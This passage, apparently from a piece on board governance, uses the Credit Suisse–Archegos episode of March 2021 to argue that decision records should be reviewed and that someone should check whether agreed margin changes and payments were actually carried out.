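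The lender can also use records of real decisions to compare what each director wrote beforehand with the final vote, and to note whether anyone changed the plan or asked for a figure that wasn't on the page. A month later, a director should be able to explain the main number in the decision, which nobody at Credit Suisse could do for the $250 million.

Someone also has to check that the company did what the board decided. The Credit Suisse committee had set its own checkpoint for the middle of the week of 15 March 2021. A check on Wednesday 17 March would have shown that Archegos had not agreed to the new margin system, that the $250 million had not arrived, and that the bank was paying Archegos $145 million that day.
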